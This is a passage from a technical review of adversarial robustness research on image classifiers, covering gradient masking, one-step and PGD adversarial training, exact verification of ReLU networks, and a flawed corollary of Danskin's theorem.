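Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which reported robustness to white-box attackers without proving it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly while staying within each paper's own limit on δ. They reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, from a published 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The accuracy of a defence that randomly resizes and pads ImageNet photographs fell from 32.8% to zero.

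Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. The ramp attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding, which gave it little protection against a stronger one.

Athalye and colleagues attacked Madry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network but could not bring its accuracy below the published claim. It kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. The other defence without obfuscated gradients, a variant of adversarial training, kept only 15% at about half that limit. Athalye and colleagues concluded that PGD training does not obfuscate gradients, partly because Madry and colleagues had already checked for all the usual warning signs. Obfuscation is likely if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, if black-box attacks beat white-box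 ones, if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, if a larger ε does not make attacks more successful, or if unlimited changes to the input still fail to bring accuracy to zero.

This verdict does not cover the PGD-trained MNIST network, which Athalye and colleagues never examined. When a paper reported results on MNIST and another dataset, they attacked only the network for the larger dataset.

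They also warned that their list of signs might not catch every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a case it misses, a defence that adds learned amounts of random noise inside an adversarially trained network and shows none of the five signs. On a hundred ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, a network without the noise kept 50.94% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and one with noise in its weights kept 60.60%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust while raising its accuracy under ordinary PGD.

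### Training that defeats one-step attacks

Nobody designs an FGSM-trained network to mask its gradients, yet it may learn to. The trainer wants the loss to be low across the whole allowed set, but FGSM reads the gradient once, at x, and jumps straight to a corner of that set. The network can therefore reach a low training loss by bending the loss surface until the gradient at x leads to a harmless corner. The loss at the FGSM point is then far below the true maximum:

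L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes this as a form of gradient masking, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, discuss such solutions under the name "degenerate global minimum". Madry and colleagues ran into an extreme example when they trained the wider of their two CIFAR-10 designs in three ways, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale:

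| Accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network | No attack | FGSM | FGSM after a random step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM-trained | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-trained | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Against PGD, the FGSM-trained network did slightly worse than the one trained without adversarial examples. It also classified FGSM-perturbed images better than unaltered ones, an effect Kurakin and colleagues had called label leaking. FGSM computes its step from the correct label, and the steps are regular enough for a network to learn to infer the label from the perturbation. When ε is small, the loss is often nearly linear across the set of allowed perturbations, so FGSM ends up close to where PGD would and is a reasonable attack to train on.

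These results do not weaken the search claim, since PGD found an adversarial example for every test image. But they show that a low loss on attacked training data is not evidence of robustness when the attack easily misses adversarial examples.

### Sudden collapse in fast adversarial training

One-step training takes so much less computation than PGD training that researchers have kept trying to make it work. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that FGSM training from random starting points can produce networks that resist PGD. They also found that it sometimes fails abruptly, which is now called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few passes through the data, and often within one, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, sometimes above accuracy on unaltered images.

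In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined the loss surface during such a collapse. They took a network that had collapsed during training at ε = 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other lengths. Its accuracy fell sharply for steps of 2/255 but stayed high for steps of 6/255. The network had become robust to perturbations close to the size used in training but remained vulnerable to smaller ones, which PGD finds because it moves in small steps. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to attacks of a fixed, fairly large size.

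They also found an early warning sign, which they call PertAlign. It is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the loss with respect to the input at the start and end of the attack. The two gradients point the same way when the loss surface is nearly linear, and their directions diverge as it bends. Fast training already computes both gradients, so PertAlign adds little computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

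Their training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to set the length of the next step. If g is the gradient at the start, g′ the gradient at the end and p the sign of g, then the loss has a slope of ‖g‖₁ along p at the start and p·g′ at the end. SORA keeps a running average v of the ratio between them, and computes

v ≈ p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

α* = α₀ / (1 − v), up to a fixed maximum

where α₀ is a constant. On a straight slope, v is 1 and the step is as long as the maximum allows. If the slope has halved by the end of the step, v is 0.5 and α* is 2α₀. This follows from treating the loss as a parabola, since a parabola whose slope has halved after a certain distance peaks at twice that distance. Each pixel then takes a step of random length between 0 and α*, so the attack doesn't keep landing in one place. Earlier remedies included larger random starts and penalties for gradients that change direction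 within the allowed set, and many of them needed tuning for each dataset. SORA consistently prevented the collapse in Teymourian and colleagues' tests with the same settings throughout, so one-step training need not end in masking.

### Thresholds in the MNIST network

Training against PGD makes it harder for a network to hide its adversarial examples, because PGD starts from a random point and recomputes the gradient after every step. The examples stay hidden only if PGD misses them on every path it might take. The best evidence that this can happen comes from MNIST.

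When Madry and colleagues inspected their PGD-trained MNIST network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter does not combine neighbouring pixels at all. It multiplies each pixel's brightness x by a constant, subtracts another constant and sets negative results to zero:

ReLU(αx − β)

The output is zero for every pixel darker than β/α and rises linearly above that. Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.4. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.3 can brighten a black pixel to 0.3 at most, so the filter's output stays at zero. The filter therefore does protect black pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image, against this attacker. The gradient at a black pixel is zero because no allowed change to that pixel has any effect.

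*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that rounding every pixel to black or white produces similarly robust MNIST networks without any adversarial training. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, partly agree. A network with rounded inputs kept 64% accuracy under all their ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.3, compared with 88% for Madry and colleagues' released network, but the median size of the smallest change that fooled the network was 0.34 for both. But when Madry and colleagues built the thresholds and other learned features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD succeeded on every test image.

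By contrast, an ℓ2 attacker with a limit of 1.5 can brighten six black pixels by 0.6 each, which takes them over the threshold of 0.4. But the gradient for a black pixel is zero until the pixel crosses the threshold, so it gives PGD no information about which six to choose. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give this explanation for why ℓ2 attacks fail on such networks, and show that the loss stays flat and then jumps, like a step function.

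Schott and colleagues measured the consequences on the released network. With an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, accuracy was 88% under repeated gradient steps but 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label and moves along the border between classes towards the original image. In ℓ∞ at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 90% under repeated gradient steps and 88% under all their attacks combined. Madry and colleagues had reported that the network kept quite good accuracy under ℓ2 PGD even at a size of 4.5. Schott and colleagues found that the smallest successful ℓ2 change had a median size of 1.4, only slightly more than the 1.1 they found for an ordinary network.

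### Averaging the gradient over noise

The Boundary Attack uses no gradients, so its success leaves open whether a better gradient attack could also have found these adversarial examples. Li and colleagues built one. At each step, they add random Gaussian noise d to the current image many times, compute the gradient for every noisy copy and follow the average:

g = average over d of ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ + d, y)

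xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α g/‖g‖₂ ]

The threshold filter shows why this helps. At a black pixel, the filter's slope is zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 lifts the pixel over the threshold of 0.4 in about 16% of the copies, and in those copies the slope is 1. The average slope is therefore about 0.16, so the attack can use the averaged gradient to determine whether brightening the pixel past the threshold will raise or lower the loss.

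Li and colleagues trained MNIST networks of Madry and colleagues' design on ℓ2 examples of size up to 4, on ℓ∞ examples of size up to 0.3, or on the two in alternation. They attacked each network in both norms:

| Accuracy on MNIST | Trained on ℓ2 examples | Trained on ℓ∞ examples | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 | 97.0% | 92.8% | 73.2% |
| Averaged gradients, ℓ2 | 96.6% | 0.0% | 18.3% |
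| PGD, ℓ∞ | 0.4% | 92.5% | 82.2% |
| Averaged gradients, ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 91.3% | 84.2% |

The ℓ∞-trained network appeared to have 92.8% accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations, but the new attack reduced this to zero. Under ℓ∞, the norm used in training, the attack lowered its accuracy by only 1.2 points.

An ℓ2 change of size 4 is large, and Madry and colleagues remark that changes about this large can confuse people too. With the limit halved to 2, the averaged attack still reduced accuracy to 41%. Tramèr and Boneh, who also used gradient-free attacks, reduced the accuracy of their own ℓ∞-trained network to 11.3% at that limit, so gradient averaging probably misses many adversarial examples.

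The attack by Li and colleagues uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, so it is a first-order attack, and Madry and colleagues' conjecture covers it. Li and colleagues call it second-order because they derive it from the curvature of the loss. If the gradient at x is zero, the best small change is in the direction in which the loss curves upwards most, and the gradient at a slightly displaced point roughly indicates that direction. Averaging the gradients over the noise removes most of the curvature information, because the noise points in opposite directions equally often and its effects on the gradient largely cancel. In practice, the method follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the loss.

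### Why both claims need a threat model

Li and colleagues' result refutes the search claim if it is meant to cover networks in general, without a specified norm or perturbation limit. PGD failed on 92.8% of the test images, and another first-order attack succeeded on all of them. The claim has to be restricted to a particular network and threat model. On the same network, for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3, PGD comes within about one percentage point of the averaged attack.

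An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 allows all ℓ2 changes up to a size of 0.3, but only some of the larger ones, so ℓ∞ training gives no reason to expect robustness to ℓ2 changes of size 4. The zero in the table therefore contradicts the claim that a PGD-trained network resists every kind of first-order attack, but is consistent with the narrower claim that PGD training protects a network against first-order attacks under the threat model it was trained on.

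Although the network trained on both norms was given ℓ2 examples throughout training, its ℓ2 accuracy fell from 73.2% under PGD to 18.3% under averaged gradients. Tramèr and Boneh found the same problem when they trained MNIST networks on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ examples together (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels). These networks learned thresholds that resisted ℓ∞ attacks but masked the gradients for the other two norms. Gradient-free attacks reduced accuracy to about 50%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also reports a strong correlation between thresholding filters and weakness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks that use only the predicted label.

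Tramèr and Boneh also found a reason to doubt the training claim in principle. Their ℓ∞-trained network had a lower loss on ℓ1 and ℓ2 examples made by gradient attacks than the networks trained on those examples. If training minimises the loss that gradient attacks can reach, a perfect optimiser would choose the masked network. The networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 examples alone seem to have become robust because training stopped at a worse solution by that measure. PGD training can therefore reward masking, and whether a network learns to mask depends on which solution training finds.

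Gradient masking can also appear when only one norm is involved. Li and colleagues tested TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and the attacked image. Their TRADES network, trained against ℓ2 attacks, kept 91.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but 81.7% under an ℓ2 attack that used averaged gradients.

They saw no similar results on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the input's many dimensions, which make degenerate solutions hard to reach. A simpler reason may be that colour photographs contain every shade of brightness, so a threshold that erased small changes would also erase much of what the network needs to recognise an object.

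### Attacks that estimate curvature

Other researchers have tried to use curvature more directly. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, adapt Newton's method, which fits a quadratic surface to the loss. Their attack moves along H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. To avoid computing the whole matrix, they estimate its product with a vector v from two nearby gradients:

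Hv ≈ [ ∇ₓL(x + ηv) − ∇ₓL(x) ] / η

with η around 10⁻⁵ or smaller. They then approximate H⁻¹g by a weighted sum of g, Hg, H²g and so on. Since every term comes from gradients, this attack is also first-order. If a first-order attacker may evaluate gradients at any point, then any method that estimates curvature in this way counts as first-order, and the line between first-order and second-order attacks nearly disappears.

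Qian and colleagues report that a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network has 42.86% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 40.59% under AutoAttack and 38.19% under their own attack. For a wider network, the figures are 43.66%, 42.62% and 39.14%. Beating AutoAttack by two to four points would be remarkable, because even Xie and colleagues' large combination of attacks barely improved on it.

Some of Qian and colleagues' numbers may be unreliable. Their PGD-trained MNIST networks classify only about 85% of unaltered digits correctly, while other groups' networks reach 98% or more. They also report exactly the same accuracies for one network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (87.95% without an attack and 56.06% under PGD), which suggests a copying error. If the CIFAR-10 results are right, PGD lowers these networks' accuracy by four or five percentage points less than the best first-order attack does, a slightly larger gap than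 those found with Auto-PGD.

### Random search on MNIST

The released MNIST network shows some sign of masking even under the threat model it was trained on. Croce and Hein attacked it in ℓ∞ at ε = 0.3, and Auto-PGD left 90.57% accuracy with either of its two losses. Square Attack, which uses random search, left 88.56%. AutoAttack's four attacks together left 88.50%, so the three gradient attacks broke only six of the 10,000 images that Square Attack had not. Square Attack beat the best gradient attack on eight of their nine MNIST networks, by 0.6 to 5.6 points, and both reduced accuracy to zero on the ninth.

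Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack that beats white-box ones as a warning sign that gradients are hiding adversarial examples. The thresholds are a plausible cause. An ℓ∞ attacker can't brighten a black pixel enough to cross a threshold, but many digits have grey pixels along their edges, and some of these are just far enough below a threshold that an allowed change could cross it. PGD gets no gradient from such a pixel through that filter, but a random search may brighten it by chance.

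This result does not contradict the search claim, which compares PGD only with other attacks that use gradients. But a defender who relied on a PGD test would have overestimated the network's accuracy by two points. More gradient computation seems to close this gap, since Liu and Tsang's attack with 100 restarts did about as well as Square Attack on a released MNIST network. Madry's group trained two copies from different random weights, so comparisons to a fraction of a point are unreliable. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack is much weaker than PGD. For ℓ∞-trained networks attacked in ℓ∞, the known attacks therefore reveal a little gradient masking on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10.

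## How far PGD falls short of exact verification

On the released MNIST network, random search fooled the network on about 200 more images than the best gradient attack did, and attacks alone cannot show how many vulnerable images remain. If a network is small enough, an exact verifier can find an adversarial example for each image or prove that none exists. Running PGD on the same images then shows how many of the vulnerable ones it misses.

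### A network as a system of constraints

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write a ReLU network as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the pixels of the altered image and the output of every unit. An ℓ∞ limit is linear because it only requires each pixel to stay between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. The weighted sums in each layer are also linear.

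The ReLU units are harder, since max(z, 0) has a bend at zero. Suppose that a unit's input z can range from l to u, with l below zero and u above it. Tjeng and colleagues add a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints on the unit's output y:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

With l = −1 and u = 3, the second and fourth constraints force y = z if a = 1, and the first and third force y = 0 if a = 0. The switch a therefore selects one side of the bend.

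A final condition requires some wrong class to have a higher logit than the correct one. Any solution to the whole system is an adversarial example, and if the system has no solution, the image has no adversarial example within the limit.

Trying every setting of the switches would take far too long, so the solver first lets each switch take any value from 0 to 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly, but it also allows some outputs that the real network could never produce. In the example above, a unit with z = 0 could output up to 0.75 (with a = 0.25) instead of 0. If this looser system has no solution, the image is robust. Otherwise, the solver fixes one switch at 0 and then at 1, solves both cases, and continues with other switches as needed. In the worst case, the work doubles with every switch.

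Many units need no switch. Suppose a unit computes x₁ − 2x₂ and each input can change by up to ε = 0.1 from the point (0.3, 0.6). Its value before the ReLU lies between −1.2 and −0.6, so its output is zero throughout the allowed set. Tjeng and colleagues calculate such ranges before they start the solver, and the number of units that might still switch predicts the running time much better than the total number of units does. Two of the MNIST networks they tested have the same design, with 4,804 ReLU units. The PGD-trained one has 546 units per image that might switch and takes 136 seconds to verify on average. The other, which Kolter and Wong (2017) trained so that its robustness could be proved, has 121 and takes 3.5 seconds.

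### PGD against the exact answer

The search claim is only about how PGD compares with other first-order attacks, whereas exact verification covers every possible attack. The gap between accuracy under PGD and the exact accuracy is therefore the most that any better attack could gain. A narrow gap supports the search claim on that network, but a wide one doesn't settle it, because it may be that no gradient attack can find the examples PGD missed.

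Tjeng and colleagues compared the two on networks from several training methods. Most of these were provably trained, meaning that the trainer lowered a proven upper limit on the worst-case loss instead of the loss that PGD reaches. The table converts their error rates to accuracies and gives a range where the solver reached its limit of 20 minutes on some images:

| Network | Training | Accuracy under PGD | Exact accuracy or proven range |
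|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 400 units, ε = 0.1 | PGD | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| MNIST, 4,804 units, ε = 0.1 | PGD | 95.90% | 92.79–95.79% |
| MNIST, 4,804 units, ε = 0.1 | Provable | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| MNIST, 4,804 units, ε = 0.2 | Provable | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| MNIST, 4,804 units, ε = 0.3 | Provable | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| MNIST, 4,804 units, ε = 0.4 | Provable | 60.78% | 51.02% |
| MNIST, 48,064 units, ε = 0.3 | Provable | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% |
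| CIFAR-10, 107,496 units, ε = 8/255 | Provable | 23.48% | 22.40–22.71% |

On the smaller PGD-trained network, no attack can beat this PGD test by more than 0.71 percentage points. But PGD missed 71 (12%) of the 572 vulnerable images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. On the larger network, the solver found adversarial examples for 11 images that PGD had missed and left about 300 images undecided, so PGD could fall short by anywhere from 0.1 to 3.1 points.

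The share of missed images grows with ε. For the provably trained networks with 4,804 units, it rises from 11% at ε = 0.1 to 43% at ε = 0.4. The gap also depends on how the network was trained. On another MNIST network, trained with a different kind of proof, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by at least 2.85 percentage points even at ε = 0.1.

PGD misses adversarial examples most often when the nearest one is almost ε away from the original image. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD from one random start per image and grouped the images by the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. A run succeeds only if the gradients lead from its starting point to an adversarial example, and there are probably fewer such starting points when all the adversarial examples lie near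 the boundary of the allowed set. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to push its adversarial examples out towards ε, which would make the network look robust under PGD when it isn't.

### An eight in the corner

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe one such failure on a picture of an eight in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They trained their network to be provably robust, using ranges like the one calculated above for every unit in every layer. With ε = 0.1, they ran PGD for 200 steps from ten random starts, and the network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. However, an exact solver found an allowed image that the network classified as a two.

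Gowal and colleagues then plotted the loss on a plane through the original image, PGD's best attempt and the solver's example. On this plane, the network made the error only in one corner of the allowed region. They give two reasons why PGD did not reach that corner.

The first is the step size. Suppose that two pixels can each change by at most 10 brightness levels, and that the loss has a narrow ridge leading up to the corner (10, 10). When the two changes differ by less than one level, increasing either of them raises the loss. Everywhere else, the loss rises as the smaller change grows and the larger one shrinks. From (10, 6), PGD with a step of 4 moves to (6, 10), then back to (10, 6), and repeats this forever without reaching the corner. With a step of 2, it moves from (10, 6) to (8, 8), which is on the ridge, and then to (10, 10).

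The other reason is that, across much of the allowed region, the gradient leads towards PGD's endpoint and not towards the corner with the two. Smaller steps would follow this misleading gradient more closely.

### Which attacks find the missed examples

Better gradient attacks can succeed on some of the examples that PGD misses. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, correct PGD in three ways. When the loss is almost zero, they aim for the second most likely class, which gives a usable gradient. They also replace each ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the gradient, because a unit that is off at the current point may switch on after the next step. They can also start PGD in a direction of high curvature, which they estimate from two gradients. The corrected attack is still first-order because it uses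 only gradients.

They tested it on provably trained networks, with five random starts for both versions of PGD:

| Network | Solver's result | PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | 52.40% (exact) | 54.96% | 54.09% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 75.81% (lower bound) | 78.96% | 77.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 49.80% (lower bound) | 51.76% | 51.18% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 22.40% (lower bound) | 23.49% | 22.86% |

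For the last three networks, Lee and Chandrakasan took the solver's results from Tjeng and colleagues, whose PGD test had left 80.30% accuracy on the MNIST network at ε = 0.3. The corrected attack lowered this to 77.35%, closing about two thirds of the gap to the true accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, accuracy under the corrected attack was within half a percentage point of the lower bound. The smooth ReLU helped most on MNIST, and the change of target class helped most on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, accuracy under the corrected attack was still 1.69 percentage points above the exact value, and Lee and Chandrakasan acknowledge that there may be other causes of failure they have not identified.

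Random search fooled two stronger MNIST networks more often than gradient attacks did. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trained one of them by combining the fast range calculation with a tighter linear relaxation. Its verified accuracy is 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Croce and Hein measured 95.32% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 94.88% with the targeted logit ratio and 93.96% under the full AutoAttack. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, which leaves only 64 of 10,000 images undecided. Square Attack, which uses random search, reached 93.97% alone, so the gradient attacks fooled the network on just one image that Square Attack had not.

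The other network is the largest that Gowal and colleagues trained for MNIST, with a verified accuracy of 91.95% at ε = 0.3. Their PGD test, with 200 steps and ten restarts, left an accuracy of 93.88%. Auto-PGD, which gradually shrinks its steps, did no better, leaving 94.79% with cross-entropy and 93.93% with the targeted loss, although it had no random restarts. AutoAttack left 92.83%, again almost entirely because of Square Attack. Smaller steps alone evidently don't find most of the adversarial examples that PGD missed on this network. As on the released MNIST network, a gradient test can overstate robustness by one or two points, even though these networks have high verified accuracy.

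### The gap on PGD-trained networks

Most of this evidence comes from provably trained networks because they are the easiest to verify, and they may not be typical. Gowal and colleagues also tried to verify PGD-trained networks, allowing the solver ten minutes per image. One of these networks had 96.27% accuracy under PGD on MNIST at ε = 0.3, but they could not prove any useful lower bound on its robust accuracy. The two PGD-trained networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested were small, and both were trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make a network easier to verify.

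Xiao and colleagues (2019) went further and combined PGD training with a penalty on units that might switch within the allowed set. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, list the results beside their own for binarised networks of the same design, in which every weight and every unit's output can take only two or three values. For the real-valued networks, the top of each range counts every image on which the solver ran out of time as robust:

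| Small convolutional network | Real-valued, PGD | Real-valued, proven range | Binarised, PGD | Binarised, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 95.13% | 94.33–94.38% | 93.47% | 89.29% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 92.05% | 80.68–81.70% | 80.70% | 66.42% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 49.92% | 45.93–47.79% | 33.70% | 26.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 26.78% | 20.27–22.74% | 24.60% | 18.93% |

At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, PGD overstated the accuracy of the real-valued network by more than ten points, whereas better first-order attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of other PGD-trained networks by only half a point to four points. The penalty may be partly responsible, since it changes how the units respond across the allowed set, and a stronger gradient attack might have found many of the adversarial examples that PGD missed. But the result shows that training on PGD examples does not guarantee that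 a PGD test will be accurate. The true accuracy of Madry and colleagues' released MNIST network could also be well below the 88.5% measured with AutoAttack.

Even exact verifiers for real-valued networks usually ignore the rounding errors that a computer makes when it runs the network. Jia and Rinard note that an attacker can exploit these errors to build adversarial examples for images that a verifier has declared robust. Binarised networks largely avoid this problem because they involve no floating-point arithmetic. They are also much faster to verify. Jia and Rinard's solver took well under a second per image and never timed out.

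Binarised networks are particularly hard to attack with gradients. Each unit outputs 1 or 0 depending on the sign of its input, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and both trainer and attacker have to substitute an artificial one. A common choice passes the gradient through unchanged when the unit's input is between −1 and 1 and blocks it otherwise. Jia and Rinard used this method to train a CIFAR-10 network against PGD at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 22.79% under PGD but only 11.13% under exact verification, so more than half of the images it still classified correctly under PGD had adversarial examples.

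They then multiplied the gradient by 1 − tanh²(αr) instead, a factor that falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as r moves away from zero. Before each pass through the training data, they reset α to the value that made PGD succeed most often. This raised the exact accuracy to 20.08%, while accuracy under PGD rose only to 24.69%. When they also trained on examples that the solver had found after PGD failed, the exact accuracy rose to 22.55%, but accuracy under PGD was still higher, at 26.41%.

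## Whether training on PGD examples lowers the worst-case loss

Jia and Rinard improved their binarised network by training it on adversarial examples that an exact solver had found after PGD failed. But even a perfect attack doesn't guarantee that training lowers the worst-case loss. The trainer changes the weights to lower the loss at the altered image the attack returned, whereas the min-max problem calls for lowering the highest loss over all allowed changes to the image. A weight change that lowers the loss at one altered image may raise it at another. An attacker doesn't face this difficulty, because a single adversarial example is enough to fool a fixed network.

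### Danskin's theorem and the 2017 corollary

For a single training image, write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), and φ(θ) for its highest value over the allowed changes:

φ(θ) = maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g(θ, δ)

The trainer needs a direction in which φ falls. This is awkward to compute directly, because the worst δ depends on the weights and may change with them. Madry and colleagues turned to a theorem that the mathematician John Danskin published in the 1960s. It requires a closed and bounded set of allowed changes, a g that is differentiable in θ, and a gradient that varies continuously with both θ and δ. Under these conditions, the slope of φ in a direction h is

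φ′(θ; h) = maximum over δ* of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

where δ* runs over all the maximisers, meaning all the allowed changes that tie for the highest loss. The slope is one-sided, so it describes a short step forwards along h and not a step backwards. After such a step, φ follows whichever of the tied changes has gained the most.

If there is only one maximiser, φ is differentiable, and its gradient is ∇_θ g at that maximiser. The trainer can then treat the attacked image as fixed and compute the gradient as in ordinary training.

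Madry and colleagues drew the broader corollary that if δ̄ is any maximiser and the gradient there is not zero, then −∇_θ g(θ, δ̄) is a descent direction for φ. One worst-case example per image would therefore be enough to find a descent direction, even if others tied with it. Later papers, including *TEAM* (2020), repeated this as an established fact. *TEAM* relies on it to justify training with a different attack.

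### The error in the proof

The proof takes h to be the gradient at δ̄. Since δ̄ is one of the maximisers, the theorem gives

φ′(θ; h) ≥ h · h = ‖h‖₂² > 0

So φ rises along h, and Madry and colleagues concluded that it falls along −h. For a differentiable function that would follow, because reversing the direction reverses the sign of the slope. It doesn't follow at a tie, where φ can have a kink. Applying the theorem to −h gives

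φ′(θ; −h) = maximum over δ* of −h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

The maximiser δ̄ contributes −‖h‖₂², which is negative. But if the gradient at some other maximiser is more than 90 degrees from h, that maximiser contributes a positive number, so the maximum is positive too. The step is sure to be in a descent direction only if the gradients at all the maximisers have a positive inner product with h.

The smallest counterexample has one weight and two allowed changes, δ = 1 and δ = −1, with g(θ, δ) = δθ. The highest loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, both changes give a loss of 0, so both are maximisers. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is 1, so following the corollary means lowering θ. But lowering θ by any amount raises the highest loss by the same amount. For example, a step to −0.1 raises it from 0 to 0.1.

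Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample to the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* and showed that the failure does not depend on the learning rate. Cevher, a coauthor, presents the |θ| example to students in *Mathematics of Data* (2023), with δ ranging over the whole interval from −1 to 1, and marks the corollary "proven wrong".

One might object that θ = 0 is already the best possible weight, so no direction could lead downhill from there. The corollary also fails where improvement is possible. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and the attacker has two options with these losses:

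A: 1 + 2a + b

B: 1 − a + b

At a = b = 0, both losses are 1. The gradients are (2, 1) at A and (−1, 1) at B. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step against the gradient at A changes the weights to (−0.2, −0.1). The loss at A falls to 0.5, but the loss at B rises to 1.1. A step against the gradient at B instead raises the loss at A to 1.1. Yet lowering b alone would reduce both losses.

### Using several maximisers at once

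Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that looks for such a shared direction, which they call Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. It takes the gradients g₁, …, g_M at several adversarial examples and finds the shortest vector among their weighted averages:

c = Σ αₘgₘ, with all αₘ ≥ 0 and Σ αₘ = 1, chosen to minimise ‖c‖₂

The inner product of c with each gradient is at least ‖c‖₂², so a short enough step along −c lowers the loss at all M examples, unless c is zero. For the two-weight network, the averages have the form (3α − 1, 1), and the shortest is (0, 1), at α = 1/3. For the one-weight example, the gradients 1 and −1 average to zero, so DDi correctly leaves the weight unchanged.

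The two-weight network also shows why the error may do little harm over a whole training run. The trainer attacks again after every update. If the first step was against A, the next attack finds B, and the steps partly correct each other:

| Highest loss, learning rate 0.1 | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one maximiser | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Shortest average of both gradients | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

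Both methods reach the same weights after three steps. Here the losses are linear in the weights, so their maximum, φ, is convex (bowl-shaped). For convex problems, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of Danskin's theorem in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient, meaning the slope of a line or plane that touches φ from below. Stepping against a subgradient may raise φ, but with suitably shrinking steps the method still converges to the minimum. This guarantee does not extend to training neural networks, because their losses are not convex in the weights.

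The measured benefit of DDi is limited. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that training was more stable. Their networks used smooth units instead of ReLUs and had no batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values according to the other images in the batch. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which most image networks have, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why. In his lecture, Cevher concedes that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

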